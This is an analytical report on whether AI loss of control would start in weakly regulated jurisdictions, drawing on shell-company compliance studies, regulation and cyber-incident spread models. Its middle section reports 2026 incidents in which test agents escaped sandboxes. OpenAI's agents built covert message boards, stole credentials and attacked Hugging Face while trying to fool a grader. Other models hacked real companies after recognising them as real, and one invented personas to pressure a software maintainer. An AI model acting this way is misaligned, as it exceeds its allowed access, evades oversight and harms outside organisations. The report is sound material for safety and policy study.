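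International rules require firms that set up companies for customers to identify the real owners. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, promotes these rules, and nearly every country has agreed to them. In 2010 and 2011 the researchers posed as 21 invented consultants of different nationalities and sent 7,146 emails to almost 3,800 such firms in more than 170 jurisdictions. Each consultant wanted a company that would limit his liability, reduce his taxes and keep his affairs confidential, and asked about the price and the identity documents required. The researchers counted a firm as non-compliant if it was willing to go ahead without any photo identification.

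Most of the emails got no reply. Of the replies, 22% required no identification, according to *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022), which compares the experiment with a later round.

They also calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of providers a customer would have to approach before one offered an untraceable company. It equals one divided by the share of approaches that produce such an offer, so a share of 5% gives a count of 20. The count was more than 25 in the offshore centres, 12 in developing countries and about 10 in the rich countries of the OECD.

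The tax havens did better than the rich countries that had written most of the rules. The United States did especially badly. American providers ignored 78% of the emails, but more than 40% of those that answered were willing to supply an untraceable company. Firms in Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada were especially lax, which fits Nussbaum's remark that states inside a rich country can act as offshore havens.

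In *Anonymous shell companies*, an overlapping team (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) applied a stricter test, under which full compliance meant asking for a certified copy of a photo identity document. They approached 1,639 firms in 176 countries, always posing as consultants from rich countries with little corruption. Of the firms that replied, 35.5% in tax havens fell short of full compliance, compared with 51.2% in OECD countries and 55.6% in developing countries. Developing countries did slightly worse than rich ones on this measure, so the gap between those two groups depends on how compliance is defined. Tax havens did best on both measures.

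Some of the emails, chosen at random, mentioned the international rules, the penalties for breaking them, or the wish of reputable businessmen to do the right thing. Firms in tax havens responded to these reminders, while firms elsewhere mostly didn't. The team had expected this because tax havens are small, earn a lot from setting up companies, and had good reason to fear the FATF's blacklist.

The same study suggests that counting AI laws may be a poor guide to how firms behave. Allred and colleagues compared the FATF's official grades for each country's rules with what firms in that country did. For two of the three relevant rules, the grades predicted almost nothing, and for the third they explained less than 4% of the variation.

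Findley and colleagues found that a broader index of financial regulation explained more of the variation in behaviour, about 17%. Stricter law went with better behaviour, but most of the variation had other causes. A second round of emails in 2020 and 2021 showed no improvement after a decade of new rules. The share of approaches that produced an offer without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, but the two rounds covered different pools of providers, so the change may mean little.

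The experiment is a reason not to judge how well a country would oversee AI by its reputation. If outside pressure could make the Cayman Islands more careful than Delaware, it might do something similar for a small state that relied on data centres for its income. But few people anywhere can tell whether an AI system is still under control, while any clerk can ask for a copy of a passport. Outside pressure can't produce the specialists, so the result applies better to states that are unwilling to oversee AI than to those that are unable to.

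### Have AI companies moved?

The case that AI developers will move to places with weaker rules still rests largely on warnings and analogies. OpenAI has warned that regulatory arbitrage will drive development to places with minimal oversight, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which disputes the idea that safety rules mean losing an international race. Others in the industry have predicted a "brain drain" to the United States, Dubai and elsewhere. Both have an interest in making these predictions, because a threat to leave is a good argument against a rule. The paper also points out that China, the rival that Western companies mention most, has required security assessments for generative AI since July 2023.

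Nussbaum's example of a company responding to a regulator is OpenAI's temporary withdrawal of ChatGPT from Italy, which shows a company leaving a strict market rather than setting up in a lax one.

Regulatory arbitrage would be hard to recognise. Companies build data centres where electricity, land and capital are available, so a new one in a lightly regulated country is weak evidence that light regulation attracted it. Better evidence would be a burst of moves, just after a safety rule took effect, to places where power was no cheaper.

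*Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) examines whether initial coin offerings, in which companies sell new digital tokens to the public, shifted to Europe after July 2017, when American regulators signalled that they would take a harder line. Token sales were well suited to regulatory arbitrage because they cost little to move. Moving a data centre or a laboratory costs much more. If issuers did move to Europe, clearer rules might have attracted them as much as looser ones, so arbitrage does not necessarily lead to the weakest jurisdiction.

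A company may not escape regulation by moving abroad. The EU's AI Act covers foreign providers that sell in the EU, and *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of ways around the Act, notes that some people see the Act's provisions on location as an attempt to stop developers from avoiding it by relocating.

A company can also take advantage of weak rules without relocating. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that developers will sell the same model everywhere but give European customers full risk assessments and everyone else the legal minimum. Running two tiers of paperwork is cheap because the expensive part is building the model. The opposing view is that the safety measures in the EU's voluntary code change the model itself, and that a separate version for each market would cost too much, so everyone would get the European version.

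If the two-tier prediction is right, a hospital in a jurisdiction with weak oversight gets the same AI as one in Paris but knows less about how it might go wrong. Failures in use would then be more likely there, and at present this seems a more realistic danger than laboratories moving to such jurisdictions in large numbers.

### Models that nobody monitors

When people use a model through its developer's website or app, the developer can watch for signs of trouble, change the safeguards or cut off a customer. The developer of an open-weight model gives up these powers. Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Open-weight models could therefore bring capable AI to countries that no AI company has considered moving to.

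The strongest open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. That lag gives little protection to a government that needs years to train inspectors. But it also weakens the case that control will fail *first* in weak jurisdictions, because a new capability will usually exist for months inside a few well-staffed companies before anyone else can download something similar. A failure that requires a new capability could therefore happen at those companies first. The spread of open-weight models better explains failures that come from neglect, such as an agent that somebody sets running and forgets.

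Open-weight models may also go unwatched in countries with strong oversight. Fewer than 30% of the countries that the World Internet Conference compared have stable arrangements for governing data, supply chains and open-source AI, and about a third have them for managing what agents may do and who is responsible. Someone running a model at home is about as hard to detect in Munich as in Lagos. The country matters more after the model has done damage and somebody has to trace it.

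The main reply to the diffusion argument is that the places with the least oversight also have the least computing power. Computing power for training is extremely concentrated. California's law on frontier AI sets a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. Outside estimates suggest that, by the end of July 2026, no developer headquartered in any of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied had trained a model that large. Their sample includes Britain, France, Germany, Japan and India. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada came closest, but both fell below the threshold. Few places other than the United States and China could therefore be home to a developer that has reached it.

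Bengio and colleagues report that AI use also varies widely, from more than half the population in some countries to probably less than 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A low rate can still mean a lot of users, because many of these countries are large. If 8% of people use AI in a country of 200 million, that is 16 million users, more than in a country of 20 million where half the population uses it. But someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for a recipe and a firm with a thousand agents each count as a user, and such firms are probably more concentrated in rich countries than users are.

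A shortage of computing power protects a country from large failures more than from small ones. Training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre, but running one copy of an open-weight model can take a single well-equipped server, or less for a small model. One copy is enough for an agent to delete a ministry's files. Thousands of agents could overwhelm their supervisors only if the country had the computing power to run them all, and most countries with weak oversight have little.

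Residents of countries with weak oversight can still rent computing power abroad, as the Kenyan freight firm did from a company in Finland. Renting gives an unsupervised user as much computing power as they can pay for. But the machines are then in a country whose authorities may well be able to switch them off, unless the hosting company ignores complaints.

Places with plenty of money and little binding law are more worrying. The United Arab Emirates comes close to fitting this description. Schwab and colleagues found only two binding provisions there, both in the data protection rules of a financial free zone in Dubai, and no duty to report serious incidents. The industry has also warned of a brain drain to places including Dubai.

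But the Emirates have the capacity to oversee AI. Two of their AI bodies have enforcement powers, one of them created in June 2026, and the central bank expects financial firms to have outside experts review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. If the government decided it needed a stricter law, it could hire the people to enforce it, while a poor state that copied the law would still have to find the engineers.

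## Where have AI systems escaped control so far?

Most known failures of AI control so far began outside jurisdictions with weak oversight, although there are several reasons to expect failures in those jurisdictions. Between April and July 2026, agents at American AI companies and a British government institute took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The best-documented case is an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

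### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To see their full ability, it had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products. It relied instead on a sandbox, a computing environment that was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and away from each other.

Agents had begun sending unsanctioned messages earlier, during training. OpenAI's technical report dates the first to 12 May, when an agent left a note in an internal service that supplied agents with software, asking others to upload a file it lacked. Other agents found the note and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet. That day, during separate research, agents wrote files to Hugging Face using login credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting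 this to the later attack.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to see what was happening. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the software service offline. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over the service, so they took it down, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with the known gaps closed. The rebuild happened to erase the message board. The leaders handling the incident did not grasp the board's significance, and testing resumed on 7 July.

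By the end of 8 July the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet. On 9 July they broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for later attacks. The same day they used another exposed credential to enter a user's account at a company that OpenAI calls only Organization 1, where they stored tools and stolen data. On 10 July they found working Hugging Face credentials on the open internet. On 11 July they ran their first commands on a Hugging Face server, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. The intrusion continued until 13 July.

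OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

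The agents were trying to pass their test, which had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that came up on the message board, 93% were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to generate the required answers without doing the tasks, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had got each answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

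Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents on the board as the attack gathered pace soon joined it, even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task. Some agents declined. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack on Hugging Face. It largely faded on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators. The investigators could not determine why so many ended then.

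Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data were affected. On 19 July agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems, which set off the alert that finally led OpenAI to investigate. Some of these agents belonged to a different unreleased model and had got in with keys and code that the earlier agents left behind. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its break-in, which meant the two companies had been investigating the same attack. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly on 21 July.

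The first alert that exposed the whole affair came 68 days after the first message and ten days after the first break-in at another organisation. OpenAI had a system that monitors its models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. When the company later ran the system on the records, it found that the system would have called in the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

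The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories, along with credentials for several internal systems. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer property they accessed was a set of test solutions stored in five datasets. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. The harm was far below Stix and colleagues' $1.4 billion threshold, so the incident is a deviation on their scale. OpenAI could also still switch the model off. It had stopped all use of the main model by 25 July, although on 29 July it found another version from the same family still running.

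Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and focused on events from 7 to 13 July, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they believe it disclosed any important removals. They had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report also omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents, which would help show how much the instructions encouraged the behaviour.

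### One testing company, four developers

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs (Anthropic, 2026, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*). Anthropic began the review on 23 July and found three break-ins the next day, the earliest of which dated from April. All three happened in tests involving Irregular, an outside company that evaluates models for AI developers. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

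In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company in four runs, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but carried on.

In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. It stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a scanner at a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. In the third, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

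Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Google had a similar problem in May, when its Gemini model broke into three companies during one of Irregular's tests, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Here too, a fictional company shared its name with a real one, and the model stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. Irregular says it notified the developers concerned in late July, but Google confirmed the incidents only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal learned of them.

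Meta said in early August that one of its models had reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in Irregular's testing and had exploited a flaw in another company's service. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Meta was still investigating. In another incident at Irregular, separate from the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models broke into a real website that had the same name as the test's fictional company, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

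The disclosures add up to eight break-ins at organisations outside these tests. The number of victims may be smaller, because the same fictional name could have sent different developers' models to the same real company.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the set-up was more at fault than the model's aims. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models for explaining away signs that their targets were real and for being willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The later account fits the evidence better, because although people left the internet connection open by mistake, Opus 4.7 kept attacking after its own reasoning had identified a real company.

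### Britain's case

Testers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access because a human attacker would have it too, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI doesn't regard the incident as an escape from the sandbox, but it was a loss of control in RAND's sense, since the testers failed to constrain what the agents did with the access.

AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, all between 25 and 28 July, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of a single effort by Mythos 5 to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

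Unusual network traffic triggered an alert on the morning of 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but it concedes that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

| Case | Where it began | Who was affected | Known harm | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | US, AI company | Hugging Face, a Modal customer, a user of an unnamed company | Code ran on 41 servers; private code and test solutions copied | 10 days from the first outside break-in to the alert |
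| Anthropic, with Irregular | US, AI company | Three organisations, including a security company | Stolen credentials; several hundred rows of data exposed; malicious code on 15 systems | About three months for the earliest case |
| Google, with Irregular | US, AI company | Three companies | Access to protected systems; extent undisclosed | Two to three months |
| Meta, with Irregular | US, AI company | One company | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
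| OpenAI, with Irregular | US, AI company | One website | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| AISI | UK, government institute | GitHub users and software maintainers | None found; the most serious attempts failed | Up to three days |

The developers have not named most of the victims or their countries, so it isn't possible to count how many of these failures crossed a border.

### Why the cases cluster

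All six cases began in the United States or Britain. Another report comes from China, where a team linked to the technology company Alibaba described an agent that mined cryptocurrency during training. That case also occurred at a well-funded organisation in a country with plenty of technical capacity.

The main reason is that these places have the strongest models. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used, so no country with weak oversight could have had the same accident first. The testers had also deliberately removed safeguards and given the models hacking tasks. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test more than a hundredfold. The 2026 cases therefore show what agents can do under unusual conditions, but are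 a poor guide to how often they go wrong in ordinary use.

The table's six rows also represent fewer than six independent failures. Four involve Irregular, which has confirmed that the same security issues lay behind Google's case and those of other developers. In the terms used for the spread claim, these failures had a shared cause, and Anthropic's failure did not lead to Meta's. If the Irregular cases count as one failure, the cluster consists of three.

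The cases fit the two-country model's prediction that the rich country will probably fail first because it has much more AI. They fit less well with its assumption that the rich country contains 95% of its failures, since agents at all four American companies got into outsiders' systems. But companies have much less reason to publish failures that stayed inside. Anthropic mentions only briefly that its models exploited various faults in its internal sandboxes without compromising anything beyond them. Without a count of such cases, nobody can calculate what share of failures is contained.

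The incidents can fairly be called contained in the everyday sense, since the known break-ins were brief and no one has reported lasting damage. AISI's team shut down its agents, and OpenAI's team did the same on 19 and 20 July, but in several other cases the harm stopped because a test run ended or a model stopped on its own. A company that runs an agent indefinitely for its own business could not rely on the run ending.

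### Failures that nobody reports

The strongest reason not to read much into this cluster is that similar failures elsewhere could easily go unnoticed. Even well-staffed companies were slow to find theirs. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest case and started looking only after OpenAI's announcement. Google's case became public because of a newspaper. A small firm with no security team and no regulator overseeing it might never look for such failures.

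The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that AI agents haven't escaped control in countries with weak oversight. Suppose, using invented figures, that agents there broke into 20 organisations in a year and each break-in had a 2% chance of becoming public. The chance that none became public would be 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. It would take about 150 break-ins for that chance to fall below 5%.

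People might also notice a failure without recognising what it was. Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in, but the explanation became clear only when OpenAI examined its own systems and the two companies compared evidence. If the agents had belonged to an operator who kept no records, the incident might have been recorded as an ordinary crime, and some losses of control may already have been counted as cybercrime in this way.

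This bias is probably worst for failures that stay within one country. A ministry that loses its files to a badly supervised agent can keep quiet about it, whereas a large foreign company's security team might notice an attack. The missing cases therefore weaken conclusions about where control fails first more than conclusions about which failures spread. Failures that spread can still go unnoticed, as Anthropic's two unsuspecting victims show.

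Reporting bias also can't explain the whole cluster. The attack on Hugging Face took previously unknown software flaws and hundreds of agents working together, and a country without a model capable of that would have no such accident to report. But Anthropic describes its models' methods in the break-ins during Irregular's tests as basic, such as exploiting weak passwords, and an older or less capable model might manage the same thing. The absence of known cases of such break-ins in weak jurisdictions is therefore very little evidence that none have happened.

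The conditions of these tests may also become common elsewhere. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable ability soon. Users of open-weight models could then recreate those conditions without a security team to raise the alarm.

### What can the strong jurisdictions' own law do?

Most known failures began in places with ample capacity, so the most immediate legal question is whether those places can hold their own developers to account. The European Union is trying to hold them to account from outside. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported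 on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts the tests outside the AI Act, The Next Web reported in October. The Act does not cover research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market. That exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and an agent inside someone else's servers is operating in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, a definition that does not fit an accident well.

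The exemption is easier to defend for OpenAI's research prototype, which the company never meant to release, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and which OpenAI sells in a version with more safeguards. If the lawyers are right, the most complete binding AI law in the world barely covers the stage at which the known failures began. Every incident with a published date also happened before the Commission's new powers took effect, which is a further difficulty for the Commission.

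California instead sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The warnings in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July are relevant to that claim, and OpenAI has conceded that some early signs could have triggered an earlier response. In its defence, the company can point out that the agents got out through software flaws that nobody had known about.

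A lawsuit like this gives developers a reason to watch their tests more closely. It could also make them less willing to publish what they find, and much of what the public knows about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI's own report. Wijk and colleagues had a similar worry about their investigation. They write that the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

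## What do cyber incidents that crossed borders show?

Older cyber incidents are better evidence about spread across borders than the AI break-ins of 2026, because investigators have worked out where several of them began, how they spread and what ended them. The 2026 break-ins are poor evidence because the public doesn't know where most of the victims are.

| Incident | Where it began | What carried it | How far it went | What stopped it |
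|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, May 2017 | North Korea, according to the US and British governments | Self-copying software that used a leaked American hacking tool | More than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries | A researcher found a kill switch the same day |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Russia's military, entering through Ukrainian tax software | A tampered update, then self-copying inside company networks | Billions of dollars of damage on three continents | It ran out of computers it could reach |
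| SolarWinds, 2019–2020 | Russia's foreign intelligence service, inside a Texas supplier | Routine software updates | Nearly 18,000 customers received the tampered update | A security firm discovered it, and agencies disconnected the software |
| Costa Rica, April–June 2022 | Criminal groups reportedly based in Russia | Separate break-ins by hand | 27 public institutions in one country | Officials shut systems down and rebuilt them |
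| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A Texas supplier, by accident | An automatic update | 8.5 million Windows devices | The supplier withdrew the update, and staff repaired machines |

Cyber incidents usually become famous because they spread, so the famous ones are useful for showing how incidents spread but not for estimating how often they do.

### How the five travelled

WannaCry was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone clicking on anything. It locked the files on each machine and demanded a ransom. Two months before the attack, Microsoft had fixed the flaw that WannaCry used, so the worm got into computers whose owners hadn't installed the fix. *Investigation* (2017), the National Audit Office's report on the damage to Britain's National Health Service (NHS), found that the worm affected at least 81 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other NHS services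 in England. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, estimates that more than 19,000 appointments were cancelled in a week.

Because of an oddity in its code, each new copy of WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web address and shut itself down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address that day, and new copies stopped locking computers, but the worm itself lingered. The National Audit Office reports that another 92 organisations contacted the address between 15 May and mid-September, although some may only have been investigating.

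NotPetya followed in June, hidden in an update to M.E.Doc, a program that many Ukrainian businesses used to file their taxes. Once inside a company, it spread by itself using the same leaked tool as WannaCry and passwords it found in computers' memory. The passwords got it into machines that had the Windows fix. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying was useless because its makers had designed it to destroy data.

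NotPetya spread beyond Ukraine largely through the private networks of international companies that did business there. Unlike WannaCry, it did not search the open internet for victims. CNN (2018) lists the advertising group WPP, the drugmaker Merck, the food company Mondelez and FedEx among the victims. The shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The White House put the damage at "billions of dollars" across Europe, Asia and the Americas, and blamed Russia's military, which denied responsibility.

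Axios also reports that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, a figure from the security company ESET. This is probably a share of infected computers rather than money, since ESET counts infections through its antivirus software and firms outside Ukraine had several of the largest known losses. Most of the infections stayed in the country where the attack began, and the attack became global because a minority reached a few big companies.

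Maersk recovered partly by luck. Andy Greenberg reported in WIRED in 2018 that NotPetya had wiped every copy of the directory that listed the company's users and computers, except one in Ghana, which survived because a power cut had taken its machine offline. The worm also hit Russian companies, including the state oil company Rosneft, which suggests that its makers couldn't control where it spread.

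The SolarWinds and CrowdStrike incidents spread through software updates, without a worm. SolarWinds sold the network management software Orion, and intruders entered its systems as early as January 2019. From February 2020 they added hidden code to a file that the company then sent out in ordinary updates, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The code gave them remote access to any customer who installed it. They used it selectively, mostly to spy on valuable targets such as US federal agencies, and nobody else noticed until December 2020.

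On 19 July 2024, the security software company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed Windows computers with what its *Executive Summary* (2024) describes as a routine configuration update. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines needed manual repair. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were disproportionately large because CrowdStrike's customers include many businesses that run critical services.

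In Costa Rica, by contrast, a criminal group called Conti began breaking into the government's systems on 17 April 2022, and another, Hive, followed on 31 May. They targeted 27 public institutions, including the finance ministry and the social security fund, according to CCDCOE's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, an entry in a legal database run by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. Conti demanded $10 million and later doubled the figure, then leaked more than 670 gigabytes of stolen data when the government refused to pay, Krebs on Security reported. The new president declared a national emergency on his first day in office.

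The ransomware attack forced Costa Rica's customs service to go back to paper. Q Costa Rica reported local estimates of lost trade ranging from $38 million a day to $125 million over two days. The country's economy produced roughly $190 million a day at the time, so even the lower estimate is about a fifth of daily output, although much of that trade may only have been delayed. The tax system took almost two months to restart, according to ASERO's *Costa Rica Ransomware Attack*. Foreign traders presumably lost some business, but no other country's ministries stopped working as a result.

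### Where the parts came from

It is hard to say which country NotPetya began in. Its author was Russian, the entry point was Ukrainian, and much of its power came from EternalBlue, a hacking tool that a group called the Shadow Brokers had stolen from the US National Security Agency and published in April 2017. Ukraine was at war that year and had limited means to check the security of a small software firm, which fits the idea that failures enter through weak jurisdictions. But the attackers were targeting Ukraine itself, not using it as an easy way into Maersk.

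The United States contributed to four of the five incidents. EternalBlue, an American hacking tool, helped spread both WannaCry and NotPetya, and SolarWinds and CrowdStrike are both based in Austin, Texas. Few governments have more technical capacity than that of the United States. This capacity helps explain why so many of the incidents involved the country, because a country that makes most of the world's widely used software and some of its best hacking tools will also be the source of many of their failures.

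The pattern of WannaCry infections also fits poorly with a ranking of countries as weak or strong. NHS Digital, the health service's technology agency, had sent critical alerts about the relevant fixes in March and April 2017, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NHS and Government to Blame for WannaCry, Says NAO*. The ICO notes that every affected organisation had the same weaknesses and could have taken simple steps to protect itself. About two-thirds of England's trusts escaped infection under the same laws and alerts, so infection depended on how well each hospital maintained its own computers.

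The attack on Costa Rica, then a middle-income country, is the only one of the five incidents in which the damage began in a small state with modest defences, and the only one in which it did not spread abroad. Weak jurisdictions may have too few outside connections to spread their failures, but this is one case, and the attackers' aims could also explain it. Conti's members were breaking in by hand to get a ransom from one government, and had no reason to make their software copy itself. A poorer country can also have enough connections for an attack to cross borders, as in 2016, when hackers used those of Bangladesh's central bank to steal money it held in New York.

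### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, a free programming language, runs about 70% of the world's websites. Two flaws in it, nicknamed PHP2Shell, let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. One of them came up in a 2024 security audit, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). PHP's small security team could not agree on a fix, and nobody then knew how to use the flaw to break in.

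In 2026, researchers at the security company Calif worked it out with help from AI. The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains the language, then arranged for the largest web hosts to get the fixes before it published them on 21 October. That day, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution. In Japan, banks and airlines suspended services.

Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The article also describes website operators spending the day working out whether they used PHP at all. Cloudflare, which shields websites from attacks, counted tens of thousands of attempts in the 45 minutes after the announcement and millions by the next day. But German, Dutch and Japanese officials told reporters that they had not seen any succeed,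 according to Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026).

Some attacks succeeded. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), a tracking page by a company that monitors internet attacks, listed 209,276 attempts against its sensors by 28 October and two confirmed successes, both from one attacker. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes a more serious campaign, which the security company Dream attributes to a Chinese group. The attackers broke into 24 firewalls, two of which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

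Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. Nobody can rerun October without the precautions, but the servers that people had not fixed provide some evidence. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that much of the internet was still vulnerable on 30 October and that the expected wave of break-ins had not reached those servers either. This suggests that the difficulty of exploiting the flaws protected people at least as much as the fixes did. Whittaker credits both and thinks the world was lucky. Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell’s Attack Path*, reports that another flaw reopened the same line of attack in November, so the danger had not passed.

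The weak point in this case was an underfunded nonprofit that most of the web depends on, and comparing the strength of governments would not have revealed it.

### When does an outbreak keep going?

Epidemiologists describe spread with the *reproduction number*, R, which is the average number of new infections that each infection causes. R can also describe the spread of computer infections. An outbreak grows while R is above 1 and dies out if R stays below 1.

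Suppose a worm is spreading in two countries, starting with 100 infections in each. In the weak country, where many computers lack the latest fixes, each infected computer infects 1.5 others on average (R = 1.5). Infections there rise to 150 in the next round, 225 in the one after, and more than 5,700 by the tenth. In the strong country, R is 0.6, so infections fall to 60, then 36, and the expected number is below one by the tenth round.

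Now let the worm travel. One infection that reaches the strong country causes 0.6 more on average, these cause 0.36, and so on. Counting the imported infection itself, the total is

1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5.

Each import therefore accounts for 2.5 infections in the strong country before that small outbreak ends. New outbreaks follow as long as the weak country keeps exporting infections. If the weak country's outbreak levels off because the worm is running short of new victims, and the country sends 20 infections abroad each round, the strong country will have about 50 at any time. While the weak country's outbreak is still growing by half each round, the strong country's imports and total infections grow at the same rate.

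In this example, the strong country can't sustain an outbreak of its own, but it also can't get rid of the worm by itself. Lowering its R from 0.6 to 0.4 only reduces the infections resulting from each import from 2.5 to about 1.7. The imports stop only if the weak country prevents more than a third of its new infections, which brings its R below 1, or if somebody cuts the connection.

Connections between countries can also keep an outbreak going when none of them has weak oversight. Suppose that in each of two careful countries, an infection causes on average 0.8 more at home and 0.3 in the other country. Neither country could sustain the worm alone, but each infection causes 1.1 in total, so the worm spreads in both.

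These are averages, and a single infection may cause no others even when R is above 1. If new infections happen at random (a Poisson distribution) and R is 1.5, about 42% of single introductions die out. A worm that tries thousands of times will still spread, but a rare event, such as one agent escaping from one company, may not lead to any further spread.

WannaCry's reproduction number (R), the average number of new infections each infection causes, was well above 1 until Marcus Hutchins registered the worm's kill-switch domain. This brought R close to zero in every country at once, regardless of how strong the jurisdiction was. NotPetya's R was very high within a company's network but low between companies, so it could severely damage Maersk without spreading to most firms outside Ukraine. The attacks on Costa Rica had a negligible R outside the country.

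### Hubs

R also hides how widely computers vary in the number of others they connect to, from a handful to thousands. A *hub* is a country, firm or service that many others connect to, so a failure there can reach all of them.

In 2001 the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani showed, in *Epidemic Spreading in Scale-Free Networks*, why hubs make outbreaks so much harder to stop. In their model, an infected computer can infect its neighbours, and after it recovers it can catch the infection again. The spreading rate λ is the speed at which an infection passes along a link, relative to the speed at which computers recover. The infection persists if

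λ > ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩,

where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links per computer and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of that number squared.

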